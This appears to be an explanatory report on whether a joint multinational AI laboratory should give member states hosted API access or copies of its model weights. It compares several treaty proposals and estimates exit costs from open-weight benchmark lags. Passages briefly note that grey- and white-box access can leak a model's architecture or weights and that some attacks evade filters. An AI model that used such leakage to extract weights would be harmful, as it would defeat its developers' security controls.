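# Hosted Access or a Copy of the Weights: What a Joint AI Laboratory Could Give Its Member States

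## What can a joint AI laboratory give its members?

A joint AI laboratory is an AI developer that several states found, fund and oversee together. Its main product would be an advanced AI model that can write, translate, program and analyse data. Many of the members could not afford to build such a model alone. Members would contribute money, staff, electricity or computer chips, and some might also give up a competing programme at home. In return, they would expect a share of the results.

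*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts the things AI developers could share with other countries into three groups: the resources that go into making AI, access to finished systems, and money. A joint laboratory could offer all three, but the question here is access, which it can provide in two basic ways. It can give each member a copy of the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, or it can keep the weights on its own computers and let members use the model over a network. The second arrangement, called hosted access, lets the laboratory stop serving a state that leaves.

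### Why nobody can prove that they have returned a model

A modern AI model is a network of simple calculating units, and its weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between them. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures the error in its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It does this over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

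Running the finished model, called inference, is separate from training it. A computer loads the weights into memory, turns the user's text into numbers, and calculates an answer piece by piece. Serving many users at once takes a lot of chips, but it does not change the weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further to adapt it to a language, a task or a body of data.

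Copying the weights takes very little time or equipment. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file. It fits on an ordinary disk drive, and a ten-gigabit network link can move it in under fifteen minutes.

Suppose a member receives a copy of the weights, later leaves the laboratory, and agrees to give the copy back. It can return the disk and let inspectors watch while it wipes its servers, but the inspectors would also have to prove that no other copy exists anywhere, and neither act shows that. The return of borrowed uranium is easier to verify, because the state has less uranium afterwards and inspectors can weigh what came back.

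Bengio and colleagues make a related point about open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Websites can take the weights down, which stops many casual users, but people who already have a copy keep it. Giving a copy to one government is a narrower act than publishing the weights. A government that cares about its reputation might well honour a promise to delete its copy, but the laboratory would have only that promise to rely on.

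### One request, from a ministry to the model and back

Hosted access for software usually runs through an API, an interface through which a user's programs send requests to a hosted model and receive its outputs. Suppose that the health ministry of a member state uses the laboratory's model to summarise hospital reports. Each report would go through roughly these steps:

1. Login. The ministry's software sends the report together with a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the ministry's account. The laboratory's server checks the key. Commercial services already do this: Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, a page of technical documentation from the developer of the Claude models, lists an error for keys that are malformed, revoked or expired, and Google documents a similar one for missing or invalid keys. To end a state's access, the laboratory would revoke that state's keys,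 and the next request would fail at this point.

2. Permission check. A valid key need not open everything. Anthropic has separate errors for a key without permission to use a particular resource and for an account that has hit its rate limit, the ceiling on how much it may send in a given period. A laboratory could therefore stop well short of a full cutoff. It could leave a member with last year's model and withhold the new one, or reduce its quota.

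3. Computation. The server passes the report to the chips that hold the weights, and the model writes a summary. The laboratory decides which version of the model answers and how many chips serve each member, so it can slow a member down by putting its requests at the back of the queue. Anthropic's service also has an error for temporary overload. A ministry that received such a message from a joint laboratory could not tell from the message alone whether the overload was real.

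4. Filtering. Other programs screen the report before the model reads it and the summary after the model writes it. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Filters also let the laboratory refuse by subject. It could accept hospital reports and reject questions about missile guidance from the same ministry.

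5. Logging. The laboratory records which account sent the request and when and, depending on the terms of service, the text itself. Logging blocks nothing, but it gives the laboratory grounds for a later refusal at login. Bengio and colleagues note that monitoring users helps developers end service for malicious ones, and that some misuse is hard to detect. The log also shows the laboratory what the ministry is working on.

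6. Reply. The summary travels back and the ministry saves it. From then on it is out of the laboratory's reach.

With hosted access, the weights stay on the laboratory's computers, so the laboratory can refuse or slow the service without help from the member state or equipment on its territory. This makes hosted access a recallable benefit, meaning one that the organisation can stop providing when a member leaves.

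### The range between a chat window and a full copy

An API is one of several forms that access can take. The table orders them by how much the member ends up holding.

| Form of access | What the member holds | What the laboratory can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Application, such as a chat website | User accounts and saved replies | All further use, and any history on the laboratory's servers |
| API | Its own software, its keys and saved replies | All further use; the software survives but needs another model |
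| Hosted fine-tuning | As with an API, plus the data it used to adapt the model | All further use, including use of the adapted version |
| Access to internals | As above, plus measurements of the model's inner workings | Further measurement, but not what the member has already learned |
| Sealed copy | Machines that contain encrypted weights it cannot read | The means to run the model, for as long as the seal holds |
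| Full copy | The weights themselves | Nothing already delivered; only updates, support and later models |

In hosted fine-tuning, the member uploads examples, such as court rulings in its own language, and the laboratory trains the model further on them. The result, often a small add-on file called an adapter, can stay on the laboratory's servers. The member gets a model that suits it better, but it also loses more if the service stops.

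Access to a model's internals is less familiar outside research. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes it for outside experts who test models for dangerous abilities, as a member's own safety institute might want to do. The paper distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each word fragment it produced, and lets the tester fine-tune it on custom data. This means the rows of the table overlap somewhat. White-box access opens all of the model's intermediate calculations and its gradients, which show how changing each weight would change the result. It also lets the tester define the goal of any further training.

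An API can provide some of this deeper access while the weights stay on the developer's servers, but it can also leak information about the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research that inferred a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities, and they warn that access to activations and gradients could let a tester recover parts of a model or even its weights. They think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably keep the risk down. That seems reasonable for a few vetted testers on short contracts, but the risk would be harder to contain with a state that has a large intelligence service and years of access.

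A sealed copy sits on the member's own territory, but the weights are encrypted and only protected hardware can use them. The laboratory might, for instance, issue a licence that expires every month unless the laboratory renews it. It can then withdraw access only if the hardware's owner cannot bypass the protections.

If the laboratory hands over a full copy of the weights, it gives up control over fixes as well as the power to cut off access. Bengio and colleagues point out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to every user at once, while a developer that has released weights cannot make anyone install one. If the laboratory found a dangerous flaw in a model it had already given to twenty governments, it would have to ask each one to fix its copy.

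Who counts as the host also depends on whether one takes the view of a user or a government. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for a US-led project, offers two routes. Users in every participating state could connect to a central API, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed entity in each state, which would then run its own API. A hospital might notice no difference, but the difference is large for its government, because under the second route the entity that can switch off the API is inside the country.

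A step down the table does not always make the model more useful. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, criticise the common picture of access as a single spectrum for this reason. They distinguish between which part of the model a developer opens, what people may do with it, and who those people are. Within one country, a joint laboratory could give schools an application, let the courts fine-tune the model, and give the safety institute access to its internals.

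### From preventing misuse to rewarding membership

Graded permissions of this kind are called structured access, a term from Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022). At the time, developers of large models mostly saw two options, publishing the model for anyone to download or showing it to nobody. Shevlane proposed a third, in which people can use and study a model, but the developer limits what they can do with it and stops them from getting round the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering the system.

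Shevlane's main example in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* was GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. OpenAI let researchers and approved companies use the model through an API, banned uses such as targeted political advertising, and could monitor users and cut off those who broke the rules. Shevlane connected this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become clear, it is too late to reverse them. A developer that has kept hold of its model can still withdraw it or narrow its use then.

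The users in this account were researchers and companies, and the purpose was to prevent harm. The idea of rewarding states with access came from other work. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an international body that would develop or acquire advanced AI. One of the paper's more speculative ideas is to offer membership and access to the body's technology to countries that join a governance regime, which might require stricter regulation or limits on military AI. Dennis and colleagues likewise describe tying access to compliance with safety protocols.

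A joint laboratory could cut off a member state by the same technical means that a company uses to cut off a customer, but the decision would be more open to dispute. A company can check its logs to see whether a customer has broken a ban on political advertising, whereas states often disagree about whether one of them has broken a treaty, and the judges may be the accused state's rivals. Shevlane noticed a milder form of this problem with GPT-3. OpenAI alone decided which uses to permit, and he suggested that a trusted, neutral third party could decide instead.

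### The power to cut off a state that stays

If the laboratory can revoke a member's access for leaving the treaty, it can also revoke the access of a member that stays. For example, State A might withdraw to build a military AI programme, and the laboratory would revoke its keys. State B might stay, pay its dues and follow the rules, but get into a trade dispute with the state that hosts the laboratory's computers. If the host pressed the laboratory to cut B off, the laboratory could revoke B's keys with the same command it used for A.

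The power to withdraw access can influence a member state even if no one uses it. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the main problems of sharing AI's benefits, since a powerful actor could press a weaker one into policies against its interests. They add that this leverage is a drawback for those who want countries to control their own technology, but may appeal to those who want to advance a leading state's interests. Kembery and colleagues, who were not writing about treaties, say governments should consider how to help "victims of access retraction".

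Rules about who may order a cutoff, and on what grounds, could reduce B's exposure, and so could moving some of the controls out of the host state. But B has to judge the risk before it joins, when nobody has tested the rules. It may decide to stay out, or it may demand a full copy of the weights as a condition of joining. If the laboratory agrees and treats its members equally, A also gets a full copy and keeps it when it leaves.

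## What do proposals for a joint laboratory say about access to the weights?

In early December 2026, seven European countries launched the European Future AI Lab, a joint laboratory for advanced AI in Paris. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit with public computing time and €800 million of private commitments over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the initial funding exceeds €1 billion, work should start in the second quarter of 2027, and the laboratory aims to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers. Once it has a model worth sharing, its founders will have to choose between hosted access and copies of the weights.

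Researchers have drafted several plans for laboratories of this kind. They mostly write at length about money and governance and briefly about the weights, sometimes only in a footnote. Four recent plans have enough detail to compare:

- In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, AI companies, and allies such as the UK, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Its computers would stand in the United States.
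- Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a research note with a draft treaty in plain English. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The proposed organisation has the working name "Intelsat for AGI", after an international satellite organisation.
- Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want mid-sized economies to pool their computers, researchers and data. They call these countries "AI bridge powers", and the United States and China are not among them.
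- Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, design a European institution modelled partly on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The UK, Switzerland and Canada could join the EU countries as founders.

| Plan | Who holds the weights | What members receive | What non-members receive | What happens on exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The project, or also a licensed entity in each member state | API access, from the project or from the national entity; used chips | Open; rivals stay outside | Members may withdraw; no rule on access afterwards |
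| Forethought | The founders, each with a part of the encrypted weights | API access, profits, votes, the right to buy advanced chips | API access, trade and some equity, while in good standing | No withdrawal article |
| Abecassis and colleagues | For the founders to decide; licensing assumed | Guaranteed, cheap access, perhaps in proportion to contributions | Possible research partnerships | No exit terms |
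| Petropoulos and colleagues | Anyone, licensed firms, or only the laboratory, depending on risk | Votes and the most sensitive models for full members; less for partial members | Open models and a place in some programmes | Expulsion for serious breaches; no rule on access after a voluntary exit |

### Who would hold the weights?

An older plan is stricter than any of these. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose a single secure facility as the only place in the world where AI research beyond a defined level of capability is allowed. A global moratorium would ban training models elsewhere with more than a set amount of computing power. This plan leaves little room for national copies, whereas the later plans all allow the weights to leave the laboratory in some circumstances.

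Belfield's plan has two routes to the model, a central API and a transfer of the weights to a licensed entity in each state. He argues that the central API makes theft or misuse of the model less likely. Transfer would suit states and companies that want the weights themselves, and running the model in several countries could be more efficient and cut delays for users. The transfer would also require a sufficiently secure information system. The entity could be a company or a public agency, and it could fine-tune the model for particular uses.

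Belfield compares this second route to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to nuclear power stations. Enrichment is the sensitive step because the same machines can make material for bombs, so it is safer to have a few plants and many customers. In his plan, the laboratory does the training, which is the sensitive and expensive step, and the licensed entities receive the trained model. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects power stations to check that nobody diverts the uranium or the plutonium that forms in the reactor. A similar agency for AI would oversee the laboratory, the transfer and the licensed entities. Its inspectors would have to check that the entities do not copy the weights, pass them on, or fine-tune the model in ways that give it dangerous abilities.

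This would be harder than inspecting nuclear fuel, because inspectors can't detect a copied model by checking for missing material, as they can with diverted uranium. They would have to continuously watch the machines that load the weights, the network links out of the building and the staff with access, because a single unobserved transfer would be enough to get a copy out. To check the fine-tuning, they would also need to see much of what the entity does with its computers, which a government may not welcome if the entity works for its army or intelligence service.

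The comparison with reactor fuel also fails when a supplier wants to withdraw access. A reactor typically needs more fuel within a year or two, so its supplier can stop deliveries. Weights do not wear out, so if a member left Belfield's partnership, its licensed entity could keep running the same model for as long as it had working chips, unless the transfer included some kind of lock.

Forethought proposes that no single state, including the host, should have access to the weights on its own. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt them and give each founder a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. The draft treaty names nine founders (the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany), so six would have to agree. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States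 and half in other founding states, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought says both measures are meant to guard against the United States taking full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI. The draft treaty includes neither the split nor the kill switches.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose narrowing access to the weights as models become more capable. At first the laboratory would publish its weights so that small firms could build on them. When a model became too risky to publish, the laboratory would license the weights to qualified firms. Those firms would help fund the laboratory's programmes in return, and could sell access to the model through secure APIs. The laboratory would host a model itself only if the security concerns were extreme, partly because hosting would require a new product team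 and they want the laboratory to concentrate on research.

A member that left during the first stage would lose very little, since anyone could download the models, but one that left during the third would lose access to the best model and have no copy. A laboratory founded now might skip the first stage for its most capable models because, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, the most advanced closed models have reportedly already passed the risk thresholds at which the weights need strong protection.

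In a note, Abecassis and colleagues leave the founders to decide whether to license the models, deploy them through a central body that members have access to, release them openly, or combine these options. They assume licensing, but only for illustration.

### What would members get for joining?

Abecassis and colleagues make the most generous promise, which is that firms in member countries would have guaranteed, cheap access to the models. What this guarantee would mean depends on the form of access, which is still open. Under central deployment, it would be a rule that the laboratory may not refuse a member. A member with a licensed copy would not need such a rule for the models it already had. Some other parts of the plan point towards copies. Abecassis and colleagues want to protect members from dependence on foreign providers, and they expect companies in member countries to do their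 own post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves. Companies could do some of this through hosted fine-tuning, but they would have more freedom with the weights.

Access might also differ between members. Abecassis and colleagues suggest that one way to adapt CERN's system of proportional contributions could be to let states contribute money, computers, data or staff, and to increase their licensing rights and access as they contribute more. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter aircraft programme, which has three tiers of partners that differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how soon. The United States gets the aircraft's advanced capabilities first, and Belfield expects the same in an AI partnership.

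Belfield also cites a less encouraging precedent, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists but had no part in its decisions, and the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. Allies that remember this would probably want their access terms in writing before they send money or engineers.

Petropoulos and colleagues propose two tiers of membership. Full members would pay substantially more, vote, and have access to models in the upper security tier. Partial members would be limited to less sensitive work, such as basic research and products that run in the cloud. Partial members would mainly have access that the laboratory can easily end, while full members might hold knowledge or weights that it cannot recover. This makes sense if the full members are trusted allies, as Petropoulos and colleagues intend,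 but the laboratory would have the least leverage over these members, whose departure would matter most.

Under Forethought's draft treaty, members receive a share of the profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions and the right to buy advanced chips. They also receive the benefits given to non-members in good standing, which include the right to buy API access. The treaty doesn't list better access to the models or a copy of the weights among the benefits of membership.

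Belfield's plan would also give the partnership priority in buying the newest chips. Once it had trained a model on them, the partnership could sell or transfer the chips to licensed entities in member states. A departing member would keep the chips it had bought but might have trouble replacing them.

### Who could vote to release the weights?

Belfield considers three voting systems: unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted partly by contributions, as in the International Monetary Fund. He thinks each risks deadlock or a decision against the United States. He considers it more likely that the US government would make the decisions and notify or consult its partners. An ally that wanted a copy of the weights would then have to persuade the US government.

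Petropoulos and colleagues would give the main decisions to a board of political representatives, one for each member country. Voting weight would depend partly on investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board, advised by independent experts, would have to approve any significant decision to distribute a model. For strategic decisions, they suggest requiring supermajorities of both the founders and all full members.

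Forethought gives exact figures. Votes follow equity, which the note divides like this:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing (half in equal shares, half by population) | 10% |
| Non-founding members, which can buy their shares in stages | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model's weights and deploying the model are both major decisions. According to the main text of the note, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block a release, but it could not force one without the support of five other founders.

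The draft treaty in the appendix keeps the two-thirds majority of votes but drops the condition about founders. If other countries bought all of the last 23%, they and the United States would together have 75% of the votes, enough to release the weights even if all eight other founders objected. The United States might not need these buyers. Companies may buy equity but get no votes, so while companies hold the 23%, or nobody has bought it, countries hold only 77 of every 100 shares. The United States has 52 of those 77. If the treaty counts only votes that someone can cast, that gives the United States 67.5% of the votes, just above two-thirds.

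The same majority would decide whether a country is in good standing, how to enforce the agreement and whether to amend the treaty. Forethought presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so the missing condition may be an oversight. But that condition would be a smaller founder's main protection against an unwanted release or an unfair cutoff.

### What would states outside the laboratory get?

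Forethought has the most developed terms for non-members. A country is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above a set threshold without permission, and has not attacked member states, by cyber attack or otherwise. The threshold is 10^27 FLOP (the total number of calculations in a training run), though the organisation could change it. Countries in good standing could buy API access to models that the project has opened to them and trade in AI products. They would also receive a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use the project's AI to violate their sovereignty. A country that lost its good standing would lose all of this, and members would shut it out of AI-related trade.

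Here, hosted access is a benefit that can be withdrawn, although the arrangement applies to outsiders. The trade ban makes the penalty much heavier than losing API access alone. The ban would also be harder to carry out, because many governments and companies would have to enforce it, whereas the project could revoke an API key by itself.

Belfield leaves the question more open. He thinks the partnership would be unlikely to invite rivals such as China because the risk of espionage would be too high, but it could share some information with them to show that it was not planning a surprise attack. He mentions the moral case for sharing with poorer countries and suggests that many agreements are more like exchanges. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, for instance, countries offer genetic resources in return for a share of the benefits. He says that further research is needed on what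 poorer countries could offer an AI laboratory. Petropoulos and colleagues would let companies and universities from non-member countries take part in particular programmes under strict security rules.

Dennis and colleagues write that, besides its model, a laboratory could offer computing power, data, skilled staff, information about training methods, and money. It could stop renting out computing power or paying dividends to a state that broke its promises, but it could not take back a training method it had explained or the skills of engineers who had worked there. A country can spend money on whatever it needs, including another company's model, but the other resources are less useful alone. For example, Dennis and colleagues note that access to a lot of advanced computing power may be of little use to a country without the technical staff to use it.

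### What happens when a member leaves?

None of the four plans has a rule on what a member may keep using after it withdraws. Belfield does discuss withdrawal, as a way for allies to influence a project that the United States controls. If the US government ignored their objections, allies could leave and end their support. He expects this possibility to make the government more careful.

Hosted access would weaken that check. Suppose Japan objected to a planned deployment and threatened to leave. If its ministries and companies relied on the central API, and the partnership ended service to states that left, Japan would seriously harm itself by carrying out the threat. With a licensed copy, it could leave and keep using the current model. Ending service to states that leave discourages members from breaking the agreement, but it also discourages them from leaving over a legitimate complaint.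 An ally that supplies something the project needs, such as chipmaking equipment, would still have some bargaining power.

Forethought's draft treaty has no withdrawal article. It is meant as an interim arrangement, which definitive terms would replace within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. Under its other provisions, a state that left before then would presumably become a non-member. It would lose its influence as a member and the right to buy advanced chips, but it would be in good standing and could still buy API access as long as it did not train a large model of its own or attack anyone. It would lose API access only if it broke the rules for non-members and the remaining members voted that it had.

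That seems a sensible distinction between leaving and becoming a threat, although Forethought does not state it explicitly. The treaty also does not say whether a departing state could keep its equity or would have to sell it. A founder that left might still have its part of the encrypted weights, and the others would have to decide whether its consent still counted towards the two-thirds.

Petropoulos and colleagues mention withdrawal only in connection with money, citing CERN, whose members commit to at least seven years of funding and can then, in theory, leave. They say more about misconduct, for which the laboratory could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology and, in extreme cases such as passing on technology without permission, expel it. Expulsion would protect later models and might deter other members, but it would not undo a transfer that had already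 happened.

Abecassis and colleagues propose no exit terms, but they argue that several member states with different interests would find it harder than a single state to keep a technology from everyone else. This is plausible when the technology is withheld from all outsiders, the case they discuss. A state that has left the laboratory is in a weaker position, because the remaining members may all be annoyed with it and each keeps its own access whatever they decide about the former member. Under the MAGIC plan, a departing state would also still be forbidden to train an advanced model of its own, because the moratorium is global.

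### Is hosting meant for security or for recall?

None of the four plans recommends hosted access as a way to cut off a member that leaves. Where Belfield favours hosting, it is only for security, to prevent theft and misuse. The same is true of Petropoulos and colleagues, whose concern is the most dangerous models. Abecassis and colleagues take no position on hosting, and cutting off former members would fit poorly with their guarantee unless the guarantee ended with membership. Forethought comes closest to arguing for such a cutoff. It would lock up the weights to guard against theft and possible seizure by the United States, but it would also use the loss of API access and trade to put pressure on non-members. A single article in the treaty could apply the same penalty to former members.

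Dennis and colleagues discuss recall mainly as a matter of safety. They write that, under some forms of access, nobody can in practice restrict or recall a widely distributed AI capability if a safety problem emerges. They also warn that if a provider withdraws a promised benefit, a country that had planned around it may be more vulnerable than it was before the promise.

The argument for withdrawing access when a state leaves therefore has to rest on bargaining. A laboratory that shares only API access can risk offering a good model to a state it does not fully trust. If it shares the weights, it has to be confident about that state's behaviour for as long as the model remains useful. With API access, however, the state has to trust the laboratory not to cut it off. The easier a benefit is to withdraw, the more a promise to provide it depends on the provider's reputation or on penalties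 for breaking the promise.

How much this matters depends on whether the state gives up a share of the benefits or a share of the power. Benefits such as money, medicines or monitored use of a model can make a country richer or healthier without much change in its power relative to the provider. A copy of the best model's weights, or a veto over how the laboratory uses that model, would change the balance of power. The distinction isn't sharp, because a large enough stream of money that nobody could stop would also make a country more powerful.

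For a small state with no advanced AI programme, API access may be a fair return for a modest contribution. A state that closed a serious programme of its own would be giving up power, and might not accept a service that others could switch off. It would have reason to fear that the host, once far enough ahead, could break its promises without serious consequences. Such a state is likely to ask for the weights. The laboratory could instead offer it a binding vote on deployment, or one of the keys needed to decrypt the model. A vote also shares power, and it ends when the state leaves. A key is less simple, because the laboratory would have to replace it after the state left.

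## How much does a member lose when its access ends?

A former member that is cut off from the laboratory's model can still download an open-weight model or buy a service from a company, so it loses the difference between the laboratory's model and the best replacement it can get. A state that leaves with a copy of the weights also loses something, because the laboratory will not send it the next model. Withholding the weights therefore discourages members from leaving only to the extent that a state loses more by leaving without a copy than with one.

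### A simple model of the loss

A rough calculation shows how big the difference could be. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the costs involved. It needs three quantities:

- g is the number of months by which the best alternative trails the laboratory's model. If g is 6, the alternative is about as good as the laboratory's model was six months ago.
- c is the yearly cost to the state of each month of lag. Abecassis and colleagues argue that using models behind the frontier makes a country's whole economy less efficient, so c should cover companies as well as ministries.
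- T is the number of months after exit that the state takes into account when it decides whether to leave. It is longer than g.

Suppose that the laboratory and outside developers improve their models at the same pace, so g stays constant. A state with hosted access falls back g months on the day it leaves and stays there. Over T months it loses:

c × g × T / 12

A state with a copy of the weights has no lag on the day it leaves. After one month the laboratory is a month ahead of the copy, and after two months it is two months ahead. After g months the alternative has caught up with the copy, so the state switches to the alternative and from then on is g months behind as well. The copy therefore helps only during the first g months, when the state's average lag is g/2 instead of g. This saves it:

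c × (g/2) × (g/12) = c × g² / 24

That saving is the extra loss the laboratory causes by withholding the weights. It is a fraction g/(2T) of the total loss under hosted access.

The table uses a five-year period (T = 60) and a cost of $100 million a year for each month of lag. For a country with a $1 trillion economy, this cost would be 0.01% of yearly output.

| Lag of the best alternative (g) | Loss with hosted access | Loss with a kept copy | Extra loss from withholding the weights | Share of the total |
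|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $1,500 million | $1,462.5 million | $37.5 million | 2.5% |
| 6.5 months | $3,250 million | about $3,074 million | about $176 million | 5.4% |
| 24 months | $12,000 million | $9,600 million | $2,400 million | 20% |

The first two rows are close to current measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The last row is a hypothetical case in which governments stop developers from releasing their strongest models. A different value of c would change the dollar amounts but not the shares.

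In the first two rows, over 94% of the loss comes from missing the laboratory's later models. The laboratory can refuse those to any former member, including one with a copy of the current model. If the loss model is roughly right, a laboratory that gives members copies of the weights keeps most of its deterrent.

### When would withholding the weights matter more?

The share rises if the state cares mainly about the near future, as a government that expects a war or an election within the year might. With T = 12, the share is 12.5% for a three-month lag and 27% for a 6.5-month lag.

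It also rises if the state can improve its copy. Suppose its engineers make progress at a fraction r of the laboratory's pace. The copy then falls behind more slowly, and the alternative needs g/(1 − r) months to overtake it. As long as this happens within the period T, the extra loss from withholding the weights is:

c × g² / (24 × (1 − r))

A state that works at half the laboratory's pace doubles the value of its copy. One that matches the laboratory's pace never falls behind, so if it keeps the weights, it loses nothing by leaving in this model. Withholding the weights would then be the only deterrent to leaving. Few states have the chips and researchers to come close to that pace, but the other members would worry most about losing those that do.

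This effect is limited, because the engineers could use much of the same work on an open-weight model. Only progress that depends on the copy itself makes the copy more valuable. If a state's data and tools add two months' worth of ability to any model, they improve the copy and the open-weight alternative equally, and the extra loss goes back to cg²/24.

A ban on rival frontier models, such as the one in Forethought's draft treaty, has a larger effect. If the ban works perfectly, the best alternative stops improving, so a state with a copy keeps its advantage of g months for the whole period. That advantage is worth cgT/12. The next table compares this with the other two cases, again for T = 60 and c = $100 million.

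| Lag at exit (g) | Extra loss, basic model | Extra loss if the state improves its copy at half the laboratory's pace | Extra loss under a perfect ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $37.5 million (2.5%) | $75 million (5%) | $1,500 million (9%) |
| 6.5 months | $176 million (5.4%) | $352 million (10.8%) | $3,250 million (18%) |
| 24 months | $2,400 million (20%) | $4,800 million (40%) | $12,000 million (44%) |

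The total loss is also much larger under a ban, because the state falls further behind every month whichever form of access it had. With a lag of 6.5 months at exit, a state with hosted access loses $18.25 billion over five years, compared with $3.25 billion without a ban. A ban already in force for two years would have opened a gap of about 24 months by itself, so the bottom row probably applies.

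No real ban would be perfect. If it limited the computation used in a training run, developers could still use better methods to improve their models below the limit. A departing state with enough chips could also ignore the ban.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are a natural baseline for g because nobody can withdraw them from a state that has downloaded them. A closed commercial model might be a better replacement. If a company sold the state a service as good as the laboratory's, g would be zero. A new joint laboratory might trail the leading companies, and a departing member could then end up with a better model than it had before. But Abecassis and colleagues point out that foreign companies can also restrict, degrade or end their service. Companies in the host state might also refuse to serve a member that left after a quarrel with that state.

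The most recent measurement of general ability is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or better score to when the open model's weights came out. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Its weights came out on November 4, 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level.

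By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. The lag grows by a day every day until such a model comes out, and then it drops. A state that left just before a release would be worse off at first than one that left just after it, but over five years the average lag matters more. The lag was longer for a government that would not use a Chinese model, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

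*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar comparison for cybersecurity. It uses a cybersecurity version of the group's main index, which combines many tests into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026) gives the scores. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 had scored 162 in April, so the best closed models passed 160 between March and April, six to seven months before the comparison. They had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores rest on only a few tests.

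The gap between open-weight and closed models varies, and is not always three months in general abilities and six or seven in cybersecurity. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was further behind in general abilities than in cybersecurity. Its general abilities were similar to those of a closed model from December 2025, and its cyber abilities matched those of one from February 2026.

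Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model, GLM-5.2, in July. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the model four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. The lag was almost seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks, which require a model to plan and carry out many steps in a row. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. For models released between January and September 2025, it had found a lag of six to ten months.

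A model that is close to the frontier overall can also be far behind it in one area. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the frontier when it came out in July 2026. But in a joint test by the UK and US government institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), it completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. The value of g for a state that leaves therefore depends on what the state uses the model for.

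Most other estimates of the lag in general ability are a little higher than Raschka's. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put it at about 4.4 months, using data from the testing organisation METR on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need.

The highest estimates of the lag come from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. The secret tests are probably the better guide, since developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Even with a ten-month lag, withholding the weights would add only $417 million, or 8.3%, to the loss in the basic model.

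In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months. At that rate, a model 6.5 months behind can handle tasks a little under half as long, and a model 24 months behind can handle tasks about a twentieth as long. The loss from lag may therefore rise faster than modeled. But Mozilla also found that open and closed models are both adequate for tasks under eight hours, so a ministry that mostly needs letters translated might lose almost nothing.

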